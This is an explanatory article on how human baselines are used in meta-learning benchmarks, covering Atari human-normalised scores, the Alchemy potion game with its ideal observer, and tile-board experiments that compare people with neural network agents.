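# Human play as a baseline for meta-learning benchmarks

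## What is being compared when people and machines learn a new task

A meta-learning benchmark measures how fast a player works out the new, unstated rules of a game or task. The player may be a person or an agent, which is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Researchers who build these benchmarks often recruit people to play the same games and compare the agent's result with theirs. The people's result is called the human baseline. Claims that a machine learns as fast as a person, or far more slowly, usually rest on a human baseline, and what they mean depends on what the researchers counted and who played.

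### Learning across tasks and within one

Meta-learning means getting faster at learning new tasks through experience of earlier tasks that share some structure. Suppose a cook wants to light the back-left burner on an unfamiliar stove with four burners and a row of four unlabelled knobs. Trying the knobs in any order, without repeats, takes 2.5 turns on average. After using a few such stoves, the cook may notice that the two left knobs always control the two left burners, although which knob controls which burner varies from stove to stove. The cook then needs 1.5 turns on average, because the first left knob tried is right half the time and the other is right the rest of the time.

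The task distribution is the set of all stoves the cook might meet, from which each new task is drawn. The connections behind the panel are the latent structure, the hidden relations that produce what the cook sees and that the cook has to infer. Some of these relations vary between stoves (which left knob controls which left burner), and some hold for all of them (left knobs control left burners). Structure learning means learning these relations rather than memorising which action worked. A cook who has only memorised "second knob from the left" will be right on half of the new stoves, but won't know which knob to try next on the other half.

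Machine-learning researchers describe the same thing as two loops, one inside the other. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes these loops for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The outer loop runs slowly over many tasks and produces a learning procedure. The inner loop applies that procedure to a single new task. The survey's example is a robot cook that trains in many different kitchens so that it can quickly find the pots and spices in one it has never entered. Learning to adapt this quickly takes far more training data than ordinary learning would, and a procedure that fits the training kitchens may do badly in a kitchen unlike any of them.

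Wang, King and colleagues (2021), in *Alchemy*, instead define meta-reinforcement learning by its outcome, as any process that makes learning faster, on average, with each new draw from the task distribution. They also describe it statistically, as a slow process that infers what all the tasks have in common and so lets a fast process infer the details of the current task from little evidence. The cook slowly infers that left knobs go with left burners, and can then work out a new stove by turning one knob.

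In the formal definition, a learner may get several attempts at each task, and the designer decides how many of the first attempts, K, go unscored. The outer loop then maximises the reward summed over the remaining attempts, averaged over all tasks in the distribution. A good learner uses the early attempts for risky experiments if K is large, but has to explore and earn points at the same time if K is zero. The choice of K matters a good deal in comparisons with people, and designers of human studies make the same choice, usually without the notation. First-run play, in which someone who has never seen the game gets one attempt at it, corresponds to K = 0.

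The two loops also show where a comparison with people is bound to be uneven. An agent's designers know, or could find out, what it trained on. A person who starts a new game has already been through something like an outer loop, but no experimenter observed it. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) attribute the expectations that people bring to a new video game to evolution, development and culture, none of which comes with a record of practice hours.

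### Chance play, an ideal observer and human players

Raw scores are hard to interpret without a reference. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives the example of two console games, one with scores between −21 and 21 and the other with scores up to 999,900. Benchmark designers can choose from three kinds of reference.

The easiest baseline to obtain is chance play. Someone who turns the knobs of a four-burner stove at random, forgetting which ones they have tried, needs four turns on average to light the right burner. An agent that does no better has learned nothing useful. If it does better, it has learned something, but the margin doesn't show what, and the size of the margin depends heavily on how crude the chance player is. In Alchemy, a video game in which players use potions to turn stones into more valuable ones, Wang and colleagues scripted a player that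 applies potions at random until a stone reaches its top value. It averages 145.7 points an episode, while the best reference player that does not know the hidden rules in advance averages 284.4. A player can therefore get about half of that score without understanding the rules that change from game to game, and an agent that understands none of them could still do well against a player that acts entirely at random.

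That best player is an ideal observer, a computed player that knows how the tasks are generated and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each observation. On the stove it needs one and a half turns. Its performance is roughly the best a player could achieve with the information available, so falling short of it points to missed inferences or poor planning rather than bad luck. Computing an ideal observer requires an explicit description of the process that generates the tasks. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for rarely combining such a description with interesting structure. Simple gambling tasks had known best solutions but little to discover, while collections of commercial video games had plenty to discover but no explicit description of what the games shared. The ideal observer also starts with full knowledge of the task distribution, which other players have to learn,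 so a player that falls short of it may still perform as well as people do.

Human players can provide a baseline for any game that a person can play. Their results show whether newcomers can work out the task from the screen and ordinary knowledge, and how long that takes, which neither chance play nor an ideal observer can establish. However, human results are not a fixed reference point, because they vary with the choice of players, the time allowed and the players' motivation. They are not an upper limit either. A score alone also cannot separate what people learned during the game from what they already knew.

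### The Atari score

For years the standard human yardstick in this field came from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 of them. The DQN is a neural network that receives the pixels of the screen and the game score, and learns to estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. A professional games tester played the same games under controlled conditions, with the sound off for person and program alike. To put all the games on one scale, the team used a formula that researchers now call the human-normalised score:

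human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of a program that picks its actions at random, so random play sits at 0% and the tester at 100%. In Pong, random play averages −20.7 points, the tester 9.3 and the DQN 18.9, according to the original study's figures as reproduced in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021). The DQN is 39.6 points above random and the tester 30.0, so the DQN's score is 100 × 39.6 / 30.0 = 132%. The same calculation gives 6.2% for the game Frostbite. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as human level, and the DQN reached that on 29 of the 49 games.

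The formula is still in use, with the professional tester as its human baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) labels this version "Expert HNS" to make clear what kind of human set the baseline. But sources differ on the tester's score for Ms. Pac-Man. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) normalises with a human score of 6,951.6, while the 2021 table has 15,693, though both credit the same study by Mnih and colleagues. The DQN's 2,311 points are therefore 30% of human level using the first score and 13% using the second.

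Whichever table is right, the formula doesn't account for practice. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that the tester had about two hours of practice on each game, while the DQN had 200 million frames, which is roughly 924 hours, or 38 days, at 60 frames a second. That is almost 500 times the tester's practice, and the program also reviewed each stored frame about eight more times during training. It learned each of the 49 games separately from scratch, so there was no outer loop for the scores to measure.

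The comparison depends heavily on how much practice the machine has had. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* gives the Frostbite learning curve for an improved version of the network, which eventually reached 83% of the professional tester's score. It had reached about 46% after 231 hours and 19% after 116 hours. After two hours, the same amount of practice the tester had, it was below 3.5%, little better than random play, which gets about 1.5%.

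Two of that paper's authors also tried Frostbite. After watching two minutes of expert play on video and practicing for at most 20 minutes, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single sessions, against the tester's average of 4,335. The paper presents this anecdote as informal. Both players had a stake in the argument, and single good sessions are not equivalent to an average over 30. Still, the scores fit the paper's broader observation that novices grasp the basics of the game within minutes.

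The 500-fold ratio is not a clean measure of learning ability either, because it compares two hours of practice in the game with 924 hours and leaves out everything the person learned earlier. The tester had probably played some of the games before, and certainly knew about jumping, falling and avoiding bears. The DQN had to learn how to interpret the screen from scratch. The ratio does show that the normalised score can completely hide a difference of that size in the amount of practice.

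Because this scale did not penalise extra practice, researchers gave their agents more of it. Fan traces the growth of training runs to 100 billion frames for Agent57, an agent that passed the average human score on all 57 games of the later standard set. By Fan's conversion, that is 52.7 years of uninterrupted play, longer than the games had existed. Fan proposed normalising against human world records, because the usual human average underrates what people can do, and limiting training to 200 million frames. The first change makes the target harder, but only the second concerns learning.

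### Intelligence as efficiency

The machine-learning researcher François Chollet turned this complaint into a definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of a system's ability to generalise, because a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can produce as much skill as they like. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking into account the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and how far the new tasks lay from anything it had prepared for. If two players end up equally good at Frostbite, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is the more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, still quotes the definition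 and derives from it a working criterion for artificial general intelligence, which is that a system can learn as efficiently as humans.

The human baseline on Atari marked a level of play, but under Chollet's definition it has to mark a rate of learning. That is much harder to obtain, because nobody can express a person's priors in units that also apply to a neural network. Benchmark designers have settled for counting moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to solve a new game, as equivalent to learning efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares an agent's moves with those of human players in a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE).

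The equivalence is loose. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that players use moves both for exploration, to learn how the game works and what its goal is, and for execution, to carry out a plan. Someone who understands a game at once but takes a roundabout path can use as many moves as someone who is puzzled for a while and then goes straight to the exit. A move count also leaves out any thinking between moves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that tests in this tradition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Using a wide variety of games reduces that risk but cannot remove it.

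### Four quantities to keep apart

A single score can easily blend whether a player solves a task with how many moves the solution took. Tsividis and colleagues measure learning efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels that a player completes by the number of levels completed per step. Someone who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005, or 0.005. Someone who wins two of the five in 160 steps and then gets permanently stuck scores 0.4 × 0.0125, also 0.005. The product therefore cannot distinguish a slow learner who completes the game from a quick one who never does, though it may work well enough for ranking many players over many games.

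Neither quantity shows how fast scores rise over repeated attempts at the same task. A learning curve does, but it can understate or overstate how well a player learns. A player who does nearly as well as possible on the first attempt has almost no room to improve, so the curve is flat. Another player may improve steeply by memorising a route through one level.

Transfer is how well learning carries over to a different task with some of the same structure. It has to be tested separately, on material the player has not practised. The cook could be tested on another stove, or perhaps on a row of unlabelled light switches. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* argues that even within a single game, Frostbite, changing the colours of the objects or the goal would severely impair the trained DQN's play until it was retrained.

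## Alchemy: a game with hidden chemistry and a known best player

Alchemy, a 3D video game that Wang and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, tests transfer in each new episode. The rules change from one episode to the next, but the principles behind them stay the same. A player who has learned those principles should need only a few experiments to work out the new rules. The researchers also built an ideal observer for the game.

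### Stones, potions and a cauldron

An episode has ten trials of sixty seconds each. Each trial starts with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each one shows its current value of −3, −1, +1 or +15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player earns a stone's value by dropping it into the cauldron before the trial ends.

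Every trial brings new stones and potions. The hidden rules that determine what the potions do, which the designers call the chemistry, stay fixed for all ten trials. The next episode has a new chemistry, drawn from 167,424 possibilities. Five regularities hold in all of them:

1. Within an episode, stones that look alike have the same value and react in the same way, and potions of the same colour have the same effects.
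2. Only eight stone appearances can occur in an episode. They form the corners of a cube, and potions move stones along its edges.
3. Potions of one colour move stones in one direction only, along parallel edges.
4. Potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. The effect of red varies between episodes, but green always does the reverse.
5. Some edges may be missing, so that a potion does nothing to certain stones, but the gaps follow set patterns.

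The values also follow a pattern. One corner of the cube is worth +15, its three neighbours +1 each, the next three −1 each, and the opposite corner −3. A stone marked +1 is therefore one step from the top value if no edge is missing.

### Working out a chemistry

In the simplest kind of chemistry, all the edges are present and each potion pair controls one visible feature. There are 3! = 6 ways to match the three pairs to size, colour and shape, and 2³ = 8 ways to set each potion's direction. That makes 48 possible assignments.

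Suppose the player dips a small, blue, round stone worth −1 in a red potion, and it becomes large and worth +1. Red must then enlarge any small stone, and green must shrink any large one. This leaves 2! × 2² = 8 ways to assign the other two pairs. A yellow potion then turns the stone purple and raises its value to +15. Pink and turquoise must control shape, and only their directions are unknown, which leaves 2 assignments. A third test, with either pink or turquoise, determines which one is correct.

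A potion that does nothing is also informative. If the red potion has no effect in the first test, 24 of the 48 assignments remain possible, and the player knows that the green potion will change that stone.

A player who ignores the regularities has to learn what each of six potion colours does to each of eight stones, which makes 48 separate effects. The number of assignments is also 48, but only by coincidence. After seeing red enlarge one stone, this player knows nothing more about how red affects the other seven, or about what green does. Testing all 48 effects would use four trials' worth of potions.

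Most episodes are harder than the example. Only a quarter use the complete cube, and in three-quarters of all episodes some potions change two features at once, so about one episode in sixteen is this simple. When edges are missing, a potion may do nothing either because it works in the wrong direction for that stone or because it is blocked. As *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021) points out, a player may also have to make a stone less valuable first to get around a gap.

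### Three computed players and two trained agents

The ideal observer keeps track of every chemistry that fits what it has seen. Before each action, it searches through the available moves and their possible outcomes and picks the move with the highest expected score at the end of the current trial. Planning over a whole episode would take too much computation, so it doesn't run experiments purely to help in later trials. A slightly better player is therefore possible in principle.

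An oracle that knows the current chemistry from the start and searches for the best sequence of moves averages only 4.1 points more than the ideal observer, so there is little room to improve on the ideal observer. Three stones worth 15 points each in all ten trials would total 450 points, but even the oracle averages 288.5 because the available potions often don't allow it.

The random heuristic is the scripted player from the previous section. When the potions run out, it also turns in any remaining stone with a positive value.

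Wang and colleagues compared these players with two reinforcement-learning agents, V-MPO and IMPALA, both with memory that lasts through an episode. V-MPO also played a symbolic version of the game, which replaces the 3D scene with a list of features and lets the agent act by naming a stone and a container. The scores in the last column below are calculated with the Atari formula, using the ideal observer in place of the human tester.

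| Player | Mean score per episode | Position between random heuristic (0%) and ideal observer (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| V-MPO, 3D game | 156.2 | 8% |
| V-MPO, symbolic game | 155.4 | 7% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 | −4% |

Each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. V-MPO's lead over the random heuristic is larger than sampling error would explain, but small given how much it trained. In the 3D game, each agent trained for 4.44 million episodes, or about 84 years of continuous play. Neither scored above zero unless it first trained on a single fixed chemistry with extra rewards for using potions. In the symbolic game, V-MPO trained from scratch for a billion episodes.

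### Why the designers concluded that the agents missed the structure

V-MPO might have scored low for other reasons, such as poor vision or clumsy handling of the stones. But it did no better in the symbolic version, which removes both problems. The team then looked at how it played.

The first measure was the number of potions used in each trial. The ideal observer used fewer in the tenth trial than in the first because by then it no longer needed to experiment. V-MPO used more than the ideal observer in the first trial and showed no such reduction by the tenth.

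They also calculated how many hidden states were still possible, given everything V-MPO had observed. Its actions had largely revealed the chemistry, so V-MPO had the evidence it needed but failed to use it. Scores alone couldn't have distinguished this fault from choosing bad experiments.

A third analysis tested whether agents used the fact that potions come in opposite pairs. The researchers built two models that look one step ahead and differ only in whether they assume these pairs, then checked which better predicted each agent's choices. The model that assumed pairs fit the ideal observer better, while the other fit both V-MPO and the random heuristic better. Cognitive scientists use the same technique on people. Researchers can also test whether a player uses a rule by removing it in a matched control task, but model fitting requires only a record of play.

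### What extra help changed

Wang and colleagues next gave V-MPO several kinds of help to find out what limited its performance. When they added a description of the true chemistry to its input in the symbolic game, its score rose nearly to the ideal observer's. A list of the chemistries that were still possible helped almost as much. With this list, V-MPO also used fewer potions in later trials and took advantage of the opposite pairs.

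In the 3D game, the same information helped less until the researchers also supplied the symbolic description of the stones and potions. V-MPO could evidently carry out the longer sequences of movements, but was poor at connecting facts about the chemistry to its visual input.

The most informative aid was a training task that gave the agent no extra information during the test. The researchers made the agent predict how many stones of each appearance and potions of each colour were present. In the symbolic game, this alone brought its score close to the ideal observer's. Predicting the chemistry helped less, perhaps because that is about as hard as playing well. The low scores in the table therefore reflect the agents' training more than any inability of such networks to learn Alchemy's structure.

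### Later machine results

Planning also helped. In *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) trained a transformer network to predict what happens next in symbolic Alchemy, using a million episodes of random play. Their agent chooses each move by simulating possible futures with this network. It significantly outscored V-MPO with a thousandth as many training episodes, though it does much more computation per move.

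Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) turned Alchemy into a prediction problem in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*. They showed a small transformer examples of potion effects from one chemistry, left out every example for one potion pair, and had it predict what a missing potion would do. The network learned to predict correctly for chemistries not in its training data.

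The network first learned to restrict its answers to the eight stones of the current chemistry, then to pick out stones one step from the starting stone, and finally to work out which side of the cube the missing potion led to. It never had to choose an experiment or earn points, so the result concerns only inference, but it does show that about two million parameters are enough to learn the shared structure when the training signal is direct.

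Language models have since played a text version of the game. The revised version of *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o. The models had no special training on the game, and when the researchers questioned them, their answers showed no knowledge of the potion pairs or the range of stone values. Each model played ten episodes in every condition.

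Without help, only two of the four models, Gemini and o4-mini, significantly outscored the random heuristic. No model improved significantly between the first trial and the last five. The researchers attribute this in Gemini's case to a strong first trial that left less room to improve, but the other three models started low.

Telling the models about the potion pairs, the range of values and the fixed effects of potions raised every average score, though Gemini's only slightly. Asking them to write a summary after each trial also raised the averages, but by less. With summaries, every model except o4-mini improved significantly over the episode. The summaries contained no information the models had not already seen, so part of their difficulty was organising a long record of play.

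Sawyer and colleagues call this improvement meta-learning, but it is learning within one task, because the chemistry stays the same for all ten trials and they cleared the record before the next episode. A smaller experiment came closer to testing learning across tasks. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash up to four records of first trials that Gemini 2.5 Pro had played with other chemistries. The effects were small and inconsistent, which suggests that the two models learned little of general use from the examples.

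The team also changed the chemistry without warning after ten trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 recovered fully when they had summaries and some of the hints, but their scores collapsed without that help. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Researchers still base test problems on Alchemy. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses an Alchemy-inspired environment with only five steps per episode, in which the agent can try any potion on any stone. Results from such a short variant can't be compared with the scores in the table.

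### The missing human scores

The published score table includes no human scores, although Wang and colleagues thank a colleague for "gathering human benchmarks". They report only that, in informal tests, motivated players with sufficient training could develop sophisticated strategies and score highly. They don't give the number of players, the hours of practice or the scores. Results from practised players also wouldn't show how well people do on their first run.

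No later study appears to have published human scores for Alchemy either. Sawyer and colleagues, who include three of the game's designers, used the oracle and the random heuristic as references. DeepMind tested people alongside its agents, but on XLand, another family of games. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) sounds similar but uses a different game, in which players search for fixed potion recipes of two or four ingredients.

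The ideal observer is more useful than a human baseline for finding out what went wrong in a game, because researchers can use it to calculate, at any point in a recorded game, what the player could have known and which move was best. A table of human scores would not have shown that V-MPO had uncovered the chemistry without using it.

But the ideal observer is given the five regularities, so only human play would show how many episodes a newcomer needs to notice that green reverses red, and whether sixty seconds is long enough to act on it. Human scores would also make middling agent scores easier to interpret. An agent that averages 200 points is 39% of the way from the random heuristic to the ideal observer, but nobody knows whether a person would beat that score in their first episode, or in their twentieth.

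### How people choose experiments

The closest human evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, Jiang and Lucas (2024) asked people online to find out which blocks in a set were "blickets", blocks that can activate a machine. Participants could put any combination of blocks on the machine, then press a button to see whether it responded.

The rule for activating the machine varied between conditions, requiring at least one, two or three blickets. Each rule had an unreliable version, in which the minimum number of blickets worked only 75% of the time. Participants were not told the rule. The set of blocks that are blickets roughly corresponds to the chemistry in Alchemy, and the number needed corresponds to a regularity that may carry over to the next task.

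The rule determines which experiments are worth doing. If one blicket is enough and the machine is reliable, testing blocks one at a time identifies every blicket. If two are needed, a single block never activates the machine, even if it is a blicket. Someone who tests six blocks individually then learns only that either one blicket isn't enough or there are none.

Participants began with one or two training tasks. The first had three blocks, so they could try all eight combinations. The final task had six or nine blocks, which gave 64 or 512 combinations. Participants had 45 seconds in the first experiment and 12 tests in the second. They couldn't try every combination, so it helped to have learned the right kind of rule in training. The two experiments had 14 conditions in total, which varied the amount of training and the rules in the training and final tasks.

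To analyse the choices, Jiang and Lucas modelled a learner that holds beliefs about the current blocks and the general rule, and carries its beliefs about the rule into the next task. The learner prefers tests with a high expected information gain, the average amount by which a test should reduce its uncertainty. It can give up some information about the current blocks to learn more about the rule.

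They compared it with three reduced versions and a player that chose at random. One reduced version assumed that a single blicket always suffices, another did not carry the rule over between tasks, and the third chose tests only for information about the current blocks. In the second experiment, the full model best predicted the tests that most participants chose. This is evidence that most of them carried the rule forward and chose some tests to learn it, even though doing so somewhat hindered the current task.

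The finding was not certain in advance, because earlier studies had found that adults, unlike children, were slow to carry over the idea that an effect needs two causes, and these participants received the same payment however well they did. Still, the best-fitting of the five models may describe people's behavior only roughly, and it did not fit every participant best. The blicket tasks are also far simpler than Alchemy, where a player has to combine several regularities, plan sequences of potions and ration a limited supply. The experiments make it plausible that people would look for Alchemy's regularities and reuse them, but they don't show how well people would score.

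## Tile tasks with and without a rule: where people and networks diverge

In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) gave people and neural networks the same simple game, whereas the blicket experiments had no machine agents and the published Alchemy results have no human scores. The researchers also built a second set of boards with nearly the same surface statistics but no underlying rule, to test whether good players were using the rule.

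### The game and its grammar

A board is a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles with one red tile already showing. The player uncovers tiles one at a time, each either red or blue, until they have found every red tile. The score is the number of blue tiles uncovered, so lower is better. Each board is a separate task, and its latent structure is whatever determines where the red tiles go.

In the 2020 study, a small grammar generates the boards. It begins with the red start tile that the player can see, and grows one of three patterns around it:

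- A chain is a straight line, horizontal or vertical. It grows by one tile at each end, so the start tile is always in the middle.
- A tree begins with two red tiles at right angles, one beside the start tile and one above or below it. It then branches in the same way from tiles already added, without ever forming a solid 2 × 2 block.
- A loop begins with a 2 × 2 block that includes the start tile, and grows by adding more such blocks.

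After each step, growth stops with probability one-half. It also stops if the next step would leave the grid.

### One board, played in two ways

Suppose the hidden pattern is a horizontal chain of five tiles in the middle of the grid. A player who knows the grammar uncovers the tiles above and below the start tile, and both are blue. Trees and loops always have a red tile directly above or below the start, so this must be a horizontal chain, and the tiles to the left and right must be red. The player uncovers them, but the board isn't finished, so the chain must continue by one tile in each direction. The player uncovers those two tiles and finishes with only two mistakes.

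Another player has learned only that red tiles tend to lie next to each other. This player may find the tiles to the left and right just as quickly. But eight covered tiles now touch the row of three, and only two of them are red. The player has no reason to try those two first, and so will probably make several mistakes.

On a loop board, where the red tiles form a compact clump, the same player would do nearly as well as one who knows the grammar. A good average on new boards therefore shows that a player has learned something transferable, but not that it has learned the rule. Kumar and colleagues show a real chain board that resembles the example. From about the fifth move, people uncovered only tiles along the line, while the agents kept uncovering blue tiles beside it.

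### Removing the rule but keeping the statistics

To separate the two strategies, the researchers needed a matched control task, which they later called a task metamer. They made the control boards in four steps:

1. They trained a small network on boards from the grammar. It learned to predict the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48, and reached about 99% accuracy.
2. They coloured a new board at random, with each tile equally likely to be red or blue.
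3. They hid one tile, had the network calculate the probability that it was red, and recoloured it with that probability.
4. They did this for all 49 tiles in random order, then repeated the whole sweep until they had done 20. The result was one control board.

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It draws samples from a complicated distribution by changing one variable at a time.

The team then compared three statistics between the rule boards and the control boards and found no significant differences. The first was the number of red tiles minus the number of blue tiles. The second was the number of neighbouring pairs that match in colour minus the number that don't, and the third was the same count for groups of three adjacent tiles.

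This is a fairly weak check. Finding no significant difference between two sets doesn't show that they are equal, and three totals can't capture larger features, such as whether all the red tiles form one connected piece. The network's accuracy doesn't guarantee a match either, because the network trained only on boards from the grammar, while the sampling starts from random noise, which looks nothing like them. The control boards therefore reflect how the network handles unfamiliar boards as well as the grammar's statistics.

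### The first study

Kumar and colleagues recruited 50 people online and assigned 25 to each set of boards. Each person played 24 boards without training. Points didn't affect pay, but players had to find every red tile before moving on, so careless play took longer.

The agents were LSTMs, networks with a memory that lasts through a board, and they learned from reward over a million boards. Separate agents trained on rule boards and control boards, then played the same test boards as the people.

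People made fewer mistakes on the rule boards than on the control boards, while the agents made more. But people outscored the agents on both sets, and the agents also did worse than a heuristic that uncovers random neighbours of red tiles, so they might simply have been poor players. The researchers therefore gave the agent a convolutional layer, which builds in information about which tiles are close together. The new agent beat people on the control boards but still lost to them on the rule boards.

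Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is hard to explain simply by one group being better at the game overall or by one set being harder for both groups. The study reports p-values below 0.0001 for all these differences, but no effect sizes.

The timing of mistakes supports the same conclusion. A player who works out the type of pattern and then follows it should make most mistakes early. On rule boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a board than in the first, while the original agents' rate fell. On control boards, the agents improved in the second half and people did not.

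Some control boards happened to be ones the grammar could also have produced. People did significantly better on these than on the other control boards, while the agents did about equally well on both. This comparison is useful because the same sampling procedure generated all the control boards, although those that fit the grammar may also have been simpler in other ways.

People improved over the 24 boards in both conditions, and significantly more when there was a rule. They evidently learned something about the rules during the experiment, but they also did fairly well from the start.

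### Eight rules and 800 people

In 2023, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues published a larger version, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*. It has eight rules, each with its own control boards. Fifty people played in each of the 16 conditions, 800 in all, and each person played 24 boards. New LSTM agents with a convolutional layer trained on two million boards for each condition.

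Boards differ in difficulty, so the team ran the neighbour heuristic 1,000 times on each one. They then expressed a player's mistakes as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the heuristic's average.

Across all eight rules, people did better on rule boards than on control boards (t = 13.8), while agents did better on control boards (t = 4.9). The article gives no effect sizes, but the t values and group sizes imply differences of about 0.98 standard deviations for people and 0.63 for agents. People outscored agents on rule boards by about 1.4 standard deviations. On control boards, agents led by only 0.1 standard deviations overall, which was not significant.

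The results vary a good deal from rule to rule, which the averages don't show. The table below summarises the results that Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues report for each rule in the article's 2022 preprint. "Neither" means that the difference was not significant.

| Rule: what the red tiles form | Easier boards for people | Easier boards for LSTM agents | Better players on rule boards | Better players on control boards |
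|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: a random pattern and its duplicate | Rule | Control | People | Agents |
| Symmetry: a shape and its mirror image | Neither | Control | Neither | Agents |
| Rectangle | Rule | Rule | People | Agents |
| Connected: a closed loop | Rule | Control | People | Agents |
| Tree: a branching shape | Rule | Neither | Agents | Agents |
| Pyramid: a stepped triangle | Rule | Control | People | Agents |
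| Cross: two intersecting lines | Rule | Rule | Neither | People |
| Zigzag: a staircase | Rule | Neither | People | Agents |

The article's text reports that people did significantly better than agents on the rule boards for seven of the eight rules. The preprint's table supports that for only five, and shows the agents ahead on trees.

Only the copy, connected and pyramid rules show the complete double dissociation. For pyramid, as for symmetry, the control boards were poorly matched to the rule boards, since two of the three statistics differed significantly between them. The dissociation is therefore clear only for copy and connected.

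The team also tested a transformer, an LSTM with an added store of past moves, and CoRelNet, a network that compares every tile with every other. Each was trained on eight million boards. All three did better on control boards overall. For the connected rule, however, only the original LSTM did better on control boards, while the other three did better on boards that followed the rule. Copy is the only rule for which all four architectures did better on control boards. The results support the claim that such networks often miss a rule, but which rules they miss depends on the network.

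The researchers also showed people and agents the same half-finished boards, with ten people for each of several rules. On a symmetry board, the agent chose a tile that had to be blue if the pattern was symmetrical, while most people chose one that had to be red. On a copy board, half the people chose a tile that had to be red under the rule, while the agent didn't choose one near the duplicate. These examples come from rules with especially large gaps between people and agents, so they don't measure the overall difference.

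### Whether the control boards favour one side

People may do well on rule boards because they already know what rectangles, crosses and pyramids look like. The instructions also told them they would be revealing two-dimensional patterns. Recognising a familiar shape from a few tiles is different from learning a new rule by playing. Kumar and colleagues accept that prior knowledge may account for part of the human advantage.

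The control boards could also favour the agents. A neural network produced the boards, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have left patterns that other networks learn more easily than people do. In their supplementary results, an agent trained only on the control boards for zigzag also did well on the control boards for all the other rules, which suggests that these boards share features that don't come from any particular rule.

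In another test, a single agent was trained on boards from all eight rules but no control boards. For seven of the eight rules, it still did at least as well on the control boards as on the boards that followed the rule. Kumar and colleagues take such results as evidence that agents learn surface statistics even from boards that follow a rule. But the results could also arise if boards made by a network are easy for networks in general. Making control boards without a network, for instance by swapping tiles until the three statistics match, would help to separate these explanations.

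Nobody has calculated how well an ideal observer would do on either set. A rule usually excludes many arrangements, so an ideal observer would probably score better on rule boards. This difference could make people's advantage on those boards look larger than it is. It can't explain why agents did worse on them, and it makes the agents' result more striking.

### Boards made by people and boards made by a network

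In a follow-up, *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) had people produce the boards instead. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others when the evidence fits several.

Each participant saw a 4 × 4 board with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The board then went to another participant with a different tile covered. This procedure is again Gibbs sampling, with people in place of the network. The researchers kept the 500 boards that came up most often, then trained a network on them and used that network to make control boards. The two sets had similar average numbers of red tiles, 8.4 and 7.4.

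An LSTM agent trained only on boards made by people still did better on boards made by the network, while fifty human players did better on the boards made by people. This repeats the earlier double dissociation, but it also fits the simpler account that each kind of player does best on boards made by its own kind. Under that account, the experiments show that people and networks expect different patterns, but the claim that only people use rules needs further evidence.

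### Training on descriptions and programs

The researchers then tried to give the agent human-like expectations by training it to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board while it learned to play. A similar prediction task helped V-MPO in Alchemy. The agent received no descriptions during the test, so any effect had to come from training.

People wrote 9 to 12 descriptions of each board and could use words such as "U shape". Other descriptions were automatically generated lists of the row and column of every red tile. Both kinds identify the board, but only the human descriptions group tiles into larger shapes.

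The team made a similar comparison with programs that draw the boards. A system called DreamCoder wrote these programs from basic commands, such as moving a pen forward or turning it. One version could also save useful sequences of commands and reuse them as single commands, which the researchers call library learning.

| What the agent learned to predict while playing | Boards on which it then did better |
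|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Made by the network |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Lists of red-tile positions | Made by the network |
| Human descriptions | Made by people |
| Programs using basic commands only | No significant difference |
| Programs with reusable commands | Made by people |

Only the agents that learned from human descriptions or from programs with reusable commands showed the human pattern. The agent that learned from human descriptions scored highest on the boards made by people but did worse than the original agent on those made by the network, so the descriptions did not improve its play in general.

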